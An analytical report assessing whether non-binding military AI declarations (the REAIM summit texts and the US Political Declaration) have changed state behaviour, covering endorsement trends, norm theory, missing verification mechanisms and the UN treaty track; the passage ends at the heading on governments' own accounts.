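# Do non-binding military AI declarations change what states do? The assessments of security analysts

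## What are the military AI declarations, and what would count as changing state behaviour?

Since 2023, groups of states have endorsed four voluntary texts on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. Three are the outcome documents of REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a summit series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. The United States wrote and promoted the fourth, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. None creates a legal duty. The texts cover more than autonomous weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023) point out in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that "military AI capabilities" also include software that advises commanders, sorts intelligence or runs a payroll. Security analysts disagree about whether the texts change what states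 do, and part of the disagreement is over where to look for the effect.

### The four texts

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. The summit's Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 short paragraphs and mostly lists what its endorsers "recognise" or "acknowledge". For example, they recognise that adopting AI too late may bring a military disadvantage and that adopting it too early may cause accidental harm. More firmly, they promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. They also invite states to write national frameworks, strategies and principles.

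At the same summit, the US State Department released the first version of the Political Declaration, with about a dozen "best practices". DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* highlighted the one saying that states should keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The final version of November 2023 omits that clause and has ten measures. Under these, senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems, and states should train users to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking. States should also be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states declare that they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. The REAIM texts contain no equivalent pledge to implement a whole list of measures.

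South Korea's foreign and defence ministries hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The summit produced the Blueprint for Action, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes as a "declarative document" in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Blueprint's 20 paragraphs (REAIM, 2024) include, in almost the same words, the nuclear clause that the United States had dropped. Endorsers also affirm that responsibility can never pass to machines and encourage states to develop procedures for the legal review of AI systems.

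Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) quotes the summit's stated aim of turning agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures". The summit's 28-paragraph text, the Pathways to Action, accordingly has a section on domestic measures. It says states should keep audit trails with a way to report incidents, and consider naming a national focal point such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Much of the thinking behind the Pathways came from GC REAIM, the expert commission that the Dutch government set up after the first summit. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, finds that the Pathways generally adopted the commission's three guiding principles.

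### Did the commitments become more specific?

Two commitments, on human responsibility and on testing, appear in some form in all four texts.

| Text | Human responsibility | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | Endorsers will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions | Endorsers recognise that adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm |
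| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Military use needs a responsible human chain of command and control | States should test systems rigorously within defined uses and across their whole life, and monitor those that keep learning |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Responsibility and accountability can never pass to machines | Endorsers commit to further discussion of measures such as testing protocols |
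| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | States and individuals bear legal and ethical responsibility; states should avoid "accountability gaps" | States should write testing requirements into policies, doctrines and procurement, and tie systems to the uses for which they have tested them |

Within the REAIM series, the testing commitment became more specific. In 2023 it was an observation, in 2024 a promise to talk, and in 2026 a recommendation that a procurement official could act on. But the Political Declaration already had a fuller testing clause than the Blueprint that followed it ten months later, so the four texts did not become steadily more specific. A state that endorsed both the Political Declaration and the Pathways also made a more detailed but weaker commitment in 2026. Endorsers of the Political Declaration say they will implement its measures, whereas the list in the Pathways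 opens with an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable".

Some of the substance weakened as the procedures became more detailed. In the Blueprint, appropriate human involvement includes measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". The matching paragraph of the Pathways is about decision-support software, which should "support, not replace" human judgement, with the degree of human involvement depending on the context, the system's function and the operator's fatigue. The nuclear clause is gone again. A paper from SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the various processes as converging on the same core principles, such as accountability and reliability. That is a reasonable description of the vocabulary, but less so of the limits that states were willing to put in writing.

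### What "non-binding" means, and why states prefer it

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, has been working on a definition of a non-binding agreement. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports the version its drafting committee settled on in May 2026: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. The Political Declaration, with its "will" clauses, fits this definition fairly well. The REAIM documents fit less well, because they consist largely of invitations and because companies and universities may also support them.

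No endorser can bring a legal claim against another for ignoring the text, and one that loses interest can decline to endorse the next document without formally withdrawing. Existing law still binds everyone, though, which makes it harder to tell whether a declaration changed what a state did. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, already obliges its parties to check the legality of new weapons. When a party to the protocol reviews an AI-enabled weapon, it is following a recommendation in the Pathways, but it was already required to conduct the review.

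The words "as such" matter because a non-binding text can still have legal consequences. In Fife's account, members of the drafting committee noted that such an agreement may count as practice that helps to interpret a treaty. It can also have binding effects under a participant's domestic law, which looks like the important route for military AI. If a defence ministry copies a testing clause into its own regulations, its officers have to follow it, even though the original text is non-binding.

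States choose non-binding texts because they are quicker to negotiate, limit sovereignty less and are easier to revise as the technology changes. The treaty route has also been blocked for years. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, a clear majority of the group wants a binding instrument, but the United States is among those opposed, and the members could not agree even on a definition of the weapons. The underlying motives, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, are that states do not want to ban applications that may prove strategically useful or to be open about sensitive tools.

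Treaty supporters see the choice of a non-binding form as a way to avoid a treaty. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, quoted in the journal's note, called the Political Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". That criticism assumes that a treaty was on offer and that the declaration drew support away from it. The first assumption is doubtful, at least for that forum, because it decides by consensus, which is why some treaty supporters want to negotiate elsewhere.

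### How a text without legal force could change anything

The usual argument is that a non-binding declaration could change state behaviour by helping to create a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave. Most research on norms starts from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, the norm's promoters try to persuade states to accept it. If enough states do, a norm cascade may follow, in which the norm spreads quickly because the remaining states feel pressure to conform or want to look legitimate. The last stage is internalisation, in which states build the norm into their own rules and routines until hardly anyone debates it, just as few armies today discuss whether to spare medical staff.

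Finnemore and Sikkink use women's suffrage to show the difference in pace. Twenty states had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. They infer from cases like this that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. They add that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A landmine ban, for example, needed the support of states that produced landmines, and two of them, France and Britain, came to support it in mid-1997. The ban spread even though the United States did not join.

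The one-third figure does not apply directly to lists of endorsers, because the suffrage figure counts states that had changed their voting laws, which is much more than supporting a statement. Internalisation, the last stage, is also disputed. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) argues that norms remain open to contest even after states have formally accepted them. A military could write human responsibility into every manual it has and still dispute what the phrase requires of an officer with twenty seconds to approve a target.

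Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish the existence of a norm from changes in behaviour. Their example is the American use of landmines in Korea. The United States kept using them but felt obliged to explain why, which was evidence that a norm existed. Similarly, a government that answers criticism of an AI targeting system by stressing that a human approves each strike shows that it knows what others expect. Its answer does not show whether that approval is a meaningful check.

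### Five levels at which an effect could appear

Endorsement is the easiest level to observe, since host governments publish lists of endorsing states, but it also requires the least from a state. The next level is national policy, which includes AI strategies, ethical principles and statements to the United Nations. Many of these are public and dated, so a researcher can check whether they came before or after a declaration and whether they share its wording.

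Doctrine, the official guidance that tells armed forces how to plan and fight, is harder for outsiders to observe. Some of it is public, such as the US directive on autonomy in weapons. Steene and Jenks cite the directive's requirement for senior-level reviews before development and again before fielding. Detailed tactics and rules of engagement are usually secret. Procurement is recorded in tenders, contract clauses, budget documents and auditors' reports. A contract that makes payment depend on passing a specified test would be strong evidence, because somebody has spent money on it. But commercial confidentiality and classification hide much of the procurement record.

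Most people who ask whether declarations work are thinking of conduct in operations, which is the hardest level to observe. The public learns about it from journalists, leaks, court cases and inquiries after something has gone wrong. To judge whether a force kept to a commitment on human judgement, an outsider would need to know what the system recommended, what the operator saw, and how long the operator took. Militaries classify all of this, partly because an enemy could exploit it. Restraint is even harder to detect, because a commander who decides against using an unreliable system produces no incident to investigate.

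The drafters did not try to open military operations to outside scrutiny. Under the Political Declaration, a state's own "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit methods and data. Steene and Jenks, one of whom helped to develop the text, confirm that the clause does not extend to outsiders. The Pathways recommend sharing information on policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security". An absence of public evidence about operations is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed there, and it does not support the claim that something did.

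### The selection effect

Even good evidence of what states do may not show that a declaration caused it. In a hypothetical case, Northland published rules for testing military AI in 2020 and endorsed a declaration in 2023. Southland had no rules when it endorsed the same declaration in 2023, and published its own in 2025. A 2026 survey would find that both endorsers have testing rules, but the declaration clearly did not produce Northland's, which came first. States that sign are disproportionately the ones that already agree. Because of this selection effect, a declaration can be wrongly credited with policies that its endorsers already had or would have adopted anyway.

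The dates alone don't establish whether the declaration led Southland to write its rules. Southland may have written them because an ally demanded them, or because an accident in 2024 frightened its air force. The evidence for the declaration's influence would be stronger if the rules repeated its phrasing, if officials credited it or early drafts cited it, or if similar states that never endorsed it had written no such rules.

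The US defence department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, three weeks before the United States unveiled the Political Declaration. Steene and Jenks trace the declaration's measure on unintended bias to one of the 2020 principles, and note that NATO had a very similar one. Because American policy shaped the declaration, finding the same ideas in American policy of that period is not evidence that the declaration influenced it.

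The opposite mistake, overlooking an effect that a declaration did have, gets less attention. Suppose a new government in Northland wants to scrap the testing rules, and officials dissuade it by pointing to the public commitment of 2023. The declaration has then made a difference, but a before-and-after comparison would miss it because the rules are the same as in 2020.

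## Do the falling endorsement numbers show that the declarations are failing?

Fewer states endorsed the Pathways to Action in 2026 than had endorsed either of the earlier REAIM texts, and neither the United States nor China endorsed it. Endorsements did fall, though the size of the drop depends on the date of the count and the denominator used. The drop is weaker evidence about the declarations' influence than it looks, since some governments decline to endorse a text because it is too strict for them and others because it is too weak.

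### How large is the drop?

Sources differ slightly on the 2023 total. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, written a month after the meeting in The Hague, counted 57 endorsing states. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported "more than 60" on the day. Courthouse News counted twenty attending nations that had not signed by the close, which would leave about 60 signatories among the 80 states at the government roundtable. The most exact figure is 57, and a difference of a few states hardly affects the comparison with 2026. Signing was also easy. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) describes the endorsers as countries that want responsible AI "higher on the political agenda".

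Later reporting has muddled China's position in 2023. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, wrote that around 60 nations "excluding China" had backed a text at the two earlier summits. Of those two, China stayed out only at Seoul. Reuters named China as a signatory in 2023, and so did Lee in the agency's report from the second summit, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. Just Security's list of 57 also includes China, along with every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

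South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 61 endorsing states for the Seoul summit. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald report, put attendance at 96 countries. The Japan Times counted 60 endorsements from the 96 countries and named Russia among the military powers that refused, but according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the organisers had not invited Russia.

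In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 attending states signed on the day. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, put the total at 40 three weeks later. The undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names.

| Count | Endorsing states | States attending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | 80 | 71% |
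| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | 96 | 64% |
| A Coruña, 5 February 2026 | 35 | 85 | 41% |
| A Coruña, 26 February 2026 | 40 | not comparable | – |
| A Coruña, later Spanish list | 45 | not comparable | – |

The UN's 193 members are a fairer base for late counts than summit attendance, because that number stays the same from summit to summit. On that base, the Blueprint had 32% of states and the Pathways have 23%. Dividing the Pathways' 45 endorsers by the 85 states that attended would suggest a recovery to 53%, but states can endorse without having attended, so some of the ten late endorsers may not be among the 85.

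Endorsements fell by 43%, from 61 at the close of the Seoul summit to 35 at the close of the A Coruña summit. Spain's later list has 45, which reduces the fall to 26%, but that comparison favours A Coruña because it uses a later total for A Coruña than for Seoul, and the Blueprint was also open to later endorsements. Forty-five is not a low figure for a text of this kind. The South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries backed the Political Declaration when the United States moved to implement it in November 2023.

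### How China and the United States came to stay out

Both governments endorsed the Call to Action, although China was already recommending that states work through the United Nations. China did not join the Political Declaration. It sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministers' dialogue, but declined to endorse the summit's outcome document.

China declined to endorse the Blueprint mainly because of its clause on nuclear weapons, according to *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, by Vestner and Cleobury in Just Security. The clause calls for human control over actions critical to "informing" and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, which arguably covers software that processes early-warning data. Two months after the Seoul summit, the Chinese and American presidents agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons,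 as RSIS noted in January 2025. China therefore seems to have objected more to the Seoul wording, or to accepting it in that forum, than to the principle. But the clause cannot be the whole explanation, because China also did not sign the Pathways, which left it out.

At A Coruña the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, said that weapons should always remain under human control and asked for rules based on broad consensus, with the UN playing "its due role". Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates his remarks and summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, that China doubted the value of vague, non-binding principles and wanted to keep room to develop its own systems. Those two reasons are hard to reconcile, since a text too vague to bind anyone would do little to restrict China's development. China's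 conduct at the UN is better evidence than a newspaper commentary. It voted for the 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI and supported a new UN process at the talks in Geneva in June 2026.

The American position changed with the administration. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts and had supported the UN's earlier work on the subject, but in October 2025 it voted against the new resolution. Explaining its vote, it warned of "centralized control over a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters" and said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Four months later it declined to endorse the Pathways.

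The reasons given for the UN vote only partly fit that second decision, since REAIM is not a UN body and has no power to control anything. Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM as it has rejected a UN role. It sent people to A Coruña but skipped the Geneva talks.

China had already stayed out in 2024, when the number of endorsements was at its highest, so the two countries did not leave at the same time.

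### Is endorsement a barometer of support for limits?

Harjani and Liu call endorsement a "barometer" of how far states support limits on military AI, and they find it worrying that fewer than half of the states attending the third summit had signed. But a simple count treats a state that refuses because it wants a treaty the same as one that refuses because it wants no limits. Austria, Brazil and South Africa did not endorse the Call to Action in 2023, and Just Security groups Austria and South Africa with the states that want a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Austria is on the Spanish list for 2026, while Brazil and South Africa are still missing. Israel, which is not known for seeking a ban, also opted out in 2023, according to Ynetnews (2023).

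Signatures have also been a poor guide to votes. RSIS finds it unsurprising that the Pathways omit the nuclear clause, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. As evidence it cites a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, on which every nuclear-armed state voted no or abstained. But the United States, France, Britain and Pakistan had all endorsed the Seoul clause a year earlier. A government could accept the clause and still dislike the resolution, which asked disarmament forums to take up the issue urgently. Even so, endorsing the clause did not mean that these four states would support further nuclear limits.

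Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. If that is right, part of the drop reflects a change in the text, and the 2024 and 2026 totals do not measure support for the same thing. This explanation isn't very reassuring, because the Pathways consist of invitations and recommendations, and governments that hesitate over those would presumably hesitate more over anything stronger.

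### Did the rift between Washington and its allies cause it?

In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Horowitz and Kahn attribute the drop to wider geopolitical divisions, especially between the United States and Europe. They argue that governments unsure of where they stand with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Several delegates in A Coruña, speaking anonymously, told Reuters much the same thing.

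The list of signatories supports this only in part. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members and 22 of the European Union's 27. The missing EU members are Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Poland and the three Baltic states border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they might not have wanted to sign something the United States would not. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed. So did Ukraine, Japan and South Korea, which have as much reason as any country to stay on good terms with the United States. Denmark signed too, only weeks after European governments had been worrying that the United States might annex Greenland.

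A rift with Washington could push an ally towards caution or towards working with other partners, so the explanation is hard to refute and predicts little about individual countries. It also explains little about the rest of the world. Only four African states (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three Latin American states (Chile, Ecuador and Panama) are on the list. Some of the absent governments may also have been nervous about Washington, but they had been giving other reasons for years.

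### What governments told UNIDIR

Before the summit, UNIDIR ran five regional consultations for the organisers, from May to December 2025. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina reports the reasons participants gave for endorsing or not endorsing the first two texts. Many states that had not endorsed the Blueprint kept attending the consultations, and she concludes that not endorsing it did not necessarily mean a lack of political will.

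Many of the obstacles to endorsement were administrative. A few states said they first saw the Blueprint at the summit, too late for an approval process that can involve several ministries. Some governments had no ministry with clear responsibility for military AI. In others, the organisers caused friction by inviting two ministries separately. Some participants mentioned visa problems and the reliance on English.

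Others objected to the substance. Some Latin American and Caribbean states feared that the nuclear clause would legitimise nuclear weapons in a region that has declared itself free of them. China disliked the same clause for different reasons. Dropping it does not seem to have brought the region in, since only three of its states are on the Spanish list. Some participants wanted the text to define which forms of human involvement are acceptable, and some saw the initiative as Western-led.

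These accounts don't fully explain the drop. A government with a strategic objection may prefer to cite paperwork. Most of the obstacles already existed in 2024, when 61 states signed, so they help explain why the total was never higher, but are less useful for explaining why it fell. Some of the ten endorsements that arrived after the summit may have been late because those governments were still waiting for clearance.

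The preference for the UN is different because the UN track grew after Seoul. A significant number of states doubted that governments should deliberate in a forum outside the UN. Some said they would put the UN first because they had few staff and little money for such meetings. RSIS calls it misleading to blame the UN track for the low total, since REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, sponsored the UN resolutions. Their sponsorship shows that they did not intend the two tracks to compete, but it does not help a foreign ministry that has only one official to cover both.

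Afina also found that states with a national policy or position on AI said it had made endorsement easier, while states without one gave its absence as a reason for holding back. This matters more for the wider question than any of the totals, because the governments themselves are describing the selection effect. At least some endorsers had a policy before they signed, so a longer list in 2026 might have meant only that more states had finished writing their strategies. Likewise, the shorter list does not show that the states on it take their commitments less seriously.

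### Can middle powers carry on without the great powers?

Vestner and Cleobury published their assessment in the week of the third summit, before anyone had counted the signatures. They are pessimistic because of the American withdrawal. They argue that a global norm cascade has become even harder to achieve with no major military power strongly engaged, and that the United States also supplies much of the world's AI technology. They still think REAIM can help states clarify the norm and build it into their own practice.

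The list of endorsing states supports them better than the total does. Even if a signature counted as adopting the norm, the Blueprint fell just short of Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold of a third of all states, or 65 UN members. The missing states are a more serious gap. Israel and the United States are not on the Spanish list, and Russia has never been invited. Of the countries most prominent in discussions of AI in current wars, only Ukraine has endorsed the Pathways.

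Horowitz and Kahn draw a different lesson from the same facts. They argue that middle powers, which created REAIM, should continue it however much or little the United States and China take part. The summits could offer smaller militaries training and shared rules, and could take over some of the capacity-building that the Political Declaration used to provide. Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, argues that middle powers should keep a code of conduct alive until the military powers come to see its value.

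How convincing this is depends on the commitment. A navy benefits from learning to test its target-recognition software properly whether or not China does the same, because unreliable software endangers its own crews. But a rule that makes an officer slow down before approving a strike could put a military at a disadvantage if the enemy has no such rule. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. The landmine ban did spread without the United States, but few armies thought that giving up mines would make them lose a war. Middle powers can probably sustain commitments that make their own forces safer, but they have much less reason to go first on restraint.

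Although endorsements have fallen, a fourth summit is planned for April 2027. The A Coruña meeting ended with no sign of another, but Kenya announced at the Geneva talks in June 2026 that Nairobi would host it, as Just Security reported. Kenya had already co-hosted the Seoul summit and a regional consultation, and it endorsed the Pathways.

The Nairobi summit could help distinguish between these explanations. If missing policies and slow clearance kept African governments from signing, more of them should sign once their strategies are finished, provided the hosts circulate the text early. If fear of Washington was the main obstacle, Poland and the Baltic states should stay out for as long as the American position lasts. There may be no declaration to sign, however, since RSIS suggests that a fourth summit should focus on putting safeguards into practice instead of producing outcome documents.

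## What do the declarations lack that would make states carry them out?

The Pathways to Action give a defence ministry a fairly clear list of things to do, but nobody is responsible for checking whether any ministry has done them. Checking and enforcing this would take national reports, regular reviews of progress, a secretariat, some way to verify what states report, and consequences for states that do nothing. REAIM's 2026 text has none of these in full, although it has weaker substitutes for some.

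### Reports, reviews and a secretariat

The closest thing to national reporting is a clause on voluntary confidence-building, which suggests that states share "appropriate information" on their policies, oversight arrangements and legal review methods. The clause has no deadline or template. It also doesn't cover the results of reviews, so a state could share everything listed without disclosing how many systems it had reviewed or whether it had rejected any.

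There is no review of progress either. The drafters wrote that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the 2023 and 2024 texts, but did not report what endorsers had done about them so far. In the last paragraph, they ask future hosts to strengthen links with industry, but not to check on endorsers' progress.

Each host government organises its own summit, and the series has no permanent staff. The Pathways mention "point of contact directories", but only in a paragraph on training and assistance. Even the number of endorsers is hard to establish. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the expert commission's final report, lists 58 and 63 endorsers for the first two texts. These figures are slightly higher than those in the lists from the time of the summits, presumably because some states joined late.

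Voluntary arrangements can include such mechanisms. The Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding 2002 text on ballistic missiles, calls for members to submit annual declarations and give advance notice of launches, which Austria circulates as the central contact. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty but has no verification system. States therefore chose to leave these mechanisms out of the AI declarations, and a treaty would not automatically include them.

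### Verification and consequences

In the Pathways, "verification" means testing whether a system meets its requirements, and nobody checks whether states follow the document. The nearest equivalent to such a check is a suggestion that states explore visits to "facilities or centres of excellence, where feasible", and the host would decide what to show.

Verification would be difficult even if states wanted it. An inspector can count missile launchers, but software may determine whether a drone waits for a human before it fires, and the drone's owner can change that software after the inspector has left. GC REAIM acknowledges that secrecy makes it harder, and more valuable, to verify what an adversary's technology can do. Treaty negotiators would face the same problem, so the lack of verification is a poor reason to prefer a treaty to a declaration.

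None of the texts sets a consequence for states that fail to carry it out, and it would often be hard to say what counts as failure. The Pathways ask states to "consider" risk assessments before deploying a system, so a government that considered one and decided against it would have complied.

Reporting and review seem most worth adding. They would take little effort, and the usual theory of how norms spread depends on governments noticing that others have moved ahead of them. If every endorser had to tell the 2027 Nairobi summit whether it had appointed a responsible AI officer and whether its purchasing rules required testing, the yes-or-no answers would show which states were lagging without exposing secrets. Such a requirement might shorten the list of endorsers, since some governments were already uneasy about signing the more concrete 2026 text.

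### What the expert commission asked for

GC REAIM published five core recommendations in September 2025, five months before the A Coruña summit. RSIS finds two of them in the Pathways.

| GC REAIM's recommendation | What the Pathways contain |
|---|---|
| Ground military AI in ethical principles and international law | Taken up |
| Agree that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Left out |
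| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, backed by training and rigorous testing | Taken up, though without the commission's call for national mechanisms to monitor compliance |
| Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society | Left out, apart from an appeal to future REAIM hosts |
| Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge | Left out, though the text promotes regional centres and "knowledge-sharing hubs" |

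A government can carry out the two accepted recommendations at home. The dialogue and the expert network would need other governments to take part.

The obvious reason the summit left out the nuclear recommendation is that nuclear-armed states dislike conditions on their arsenals, but the commission had given them an easy option. Although the recommendation's heading calls for agreement "at a legally binding level", the explanation underneath allows "either national policy declarations or an international agreement" and adds that several nuclear powers already hold this position. The summit could have invited the others to declare the same thing but did not, so the objection cannot have been only to a binding treaty.

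RSIS's explanation for the dialogue and the expert network is that states are wary of new multilateral platforms because sustaining them takes resources. This is plausible for a small foreign ministry but less so as a general explanation. The commission made a modest proposal for a yearly REAIM meeting that might later move to an existing secretariat or into the UN. Moreover, in June 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a permanent centre on AI, peace and security. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had contributed funding, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Governments could evidently find some money for a permanent platform that placed no obligations on them.

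### The Political Declaration's working groups

The US-led Political Declaration did lead to a follow-up process. Its endorsers had promised to keep discussing how to implement it, and they met outside Washington in March 2024 for their first plenary. They set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led one on assurance, which covered testing and safeguards against unintended behaviour. Canada and Portugal led one on accountability, which included the training of operators, and Austria led one on oversight, which included legal review. Officials could compare how they handled particular clauses, but the groups had no power to inspect anything or demand reports.

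Just Security reported in July 2026 that the United States had suspended its efforts "despite considerable traction among like-minded states". Four other governments had leading roles in the working groups, but that does not seem to have been enough to keep the process going. The endorsements still stand, so the remaining states are still pledged to release information about how they implement the measures, but they no longer have a plenary where someone could ask for it.

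A process that depends on one government can start quickly, because that government supplies the staff and meeting rooms, but it can also stop when that government changes its mind. REAIM has survived the American refusal to endorse its latest text partly because different countries take turns hosting, but it has to wait for volunteers. The third summit slipped from late 2025 to February 2026, and RSIS thinks it lost momentum because of the delay. A small secretariat funded by several governments would take longer to set up, but no single government could close it.

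### Is "responsible AI" too vague to carry out?

Better implementation mechanisms would not help much if nobody could say what the commitments require. Critics often say that "responsible AI" is vague enough to suit every government, and that states can cite their signatures as progress while they put off binding law.

The first half of this is largely right. The Pathways use the word "appropriate" six times without defining it. The degree of human involvement, for instance, need only be "appropriate" to the circumstances. One army might give an analyst an hour to examine each target the software recommends, while another has an officer approve fifty at once. Both could call their procedure appropriate. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a text that covers both maintenance software and targeting, but the drafters could have written a separate, stricter paragraph for targeting.

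There is less evidence that the declarations delay binding law. Before the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, seven countries proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At least four of them (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) had also endorsed the Pathways. The Netherlands, a founder of REAIM, oversaw the expert talks that produced an agreed text on these weapons in September, as Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported. Supporting a declaration didn't stop these governments from working on binding rules. The suspicion that declarations delay binding law was more plausible in 2023, when the United States was promoting its own declaration while opposing a treaty.

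Defenders of the informal forums reply that these reach militaries and companies that treaty talks do not. Just Security credits REAIM with being able to bring in the private sector in particular. Companies matter because they make many of the decisions that determine whether a system is reliable, long before an army buys it. A rule about human judgement is of little use if the designers have built a screen that shows the operator a recommendation but not the reasons for it. The Pathways invite industry to work on this sort of design problem, but otherwise they mostly ask governments to "raise awareness" of the REAIM texts among their firms.

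This advantage is also shrinking. Companies and campaign groups can already attend the expert talks on autonomous weapons, although only states that have joined the convention can vote. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is a voluntary guideline for companies, and UNIDIR was still consulting software developers, investors and subcontractors about it in October. Just Security suggests that the organisers in Nairobi will have to work out what REAIM adds, and proposes that REAIM give countries of the global south better access to the people who build the technology.

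### The UN and treaty routes

Many governments would rather move the whole subject into the UN. A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 set up three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva the following June. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the mandate was for states to share perspectives and for UNODA to write a "factual summary", so the meeting could not produce commitments. The UN transcript shows that the Dutch delegate, when introducing the resolution, said its sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint".

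Just Security reported that most states at the exchanges wanted a new UN process, and many saw a working group open to all members as the obvious form. Several wanted it to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building or the design of responsible systems. Russia was willing to talk only in a forum that works by consensus and includes all the big powers, which is difficult to arrange while the United States stays away.

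On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a third Dutch-Korean resolution on military AI. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports 171 votes in favour, compared with the 165 that the United Nations recorded for the first resolution in 2024. The new resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. This sounds close to the permanent dialogue that GC REAIM wanted and REAIM's own members left out, but it would have far wider membership. However, "dialogue" suggests something weaker than the working group many states had asked for in June, and the phrase doesn't imply national reports or reviews of progress.

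The treaty route was tested three weeks later at the review conference. It is narrower, because it covers autonomous weapons and would exclude most decision-support software. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced broad backing for binding rules, but any member could block them under the convention's consensus rule.

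*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. It appeared in a newsletter of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions.

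The Associated Press confirms that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short. After years of treaty talks, states have again promised only more talks, and any instrument they eventually produce may also be non-binding.

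Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The most likely place is the General Assembly, which decides by majority, so no single country could block a mandate. Just Security, writing before the review conference, suggested that a consensus rule might make Russia and the United States more willing to join a new UN process on military AI. The night in Geneva is a strong reason not to adopt such a rule. Without one, however, a majority could write a treaty that the two countries never join, and the treaty would not bind them.

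## Have the declarations shaped military doctrine and procurement?

The declarations do not require states to report what they have done, so the evidence for an effect comes from governments' own accounts and the rules they publish. The accounts are fairly encouraging, but the published rules are less so because most of the well-documented ones began as national policy before the first summit in The Hague.

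### Governments' own accounts

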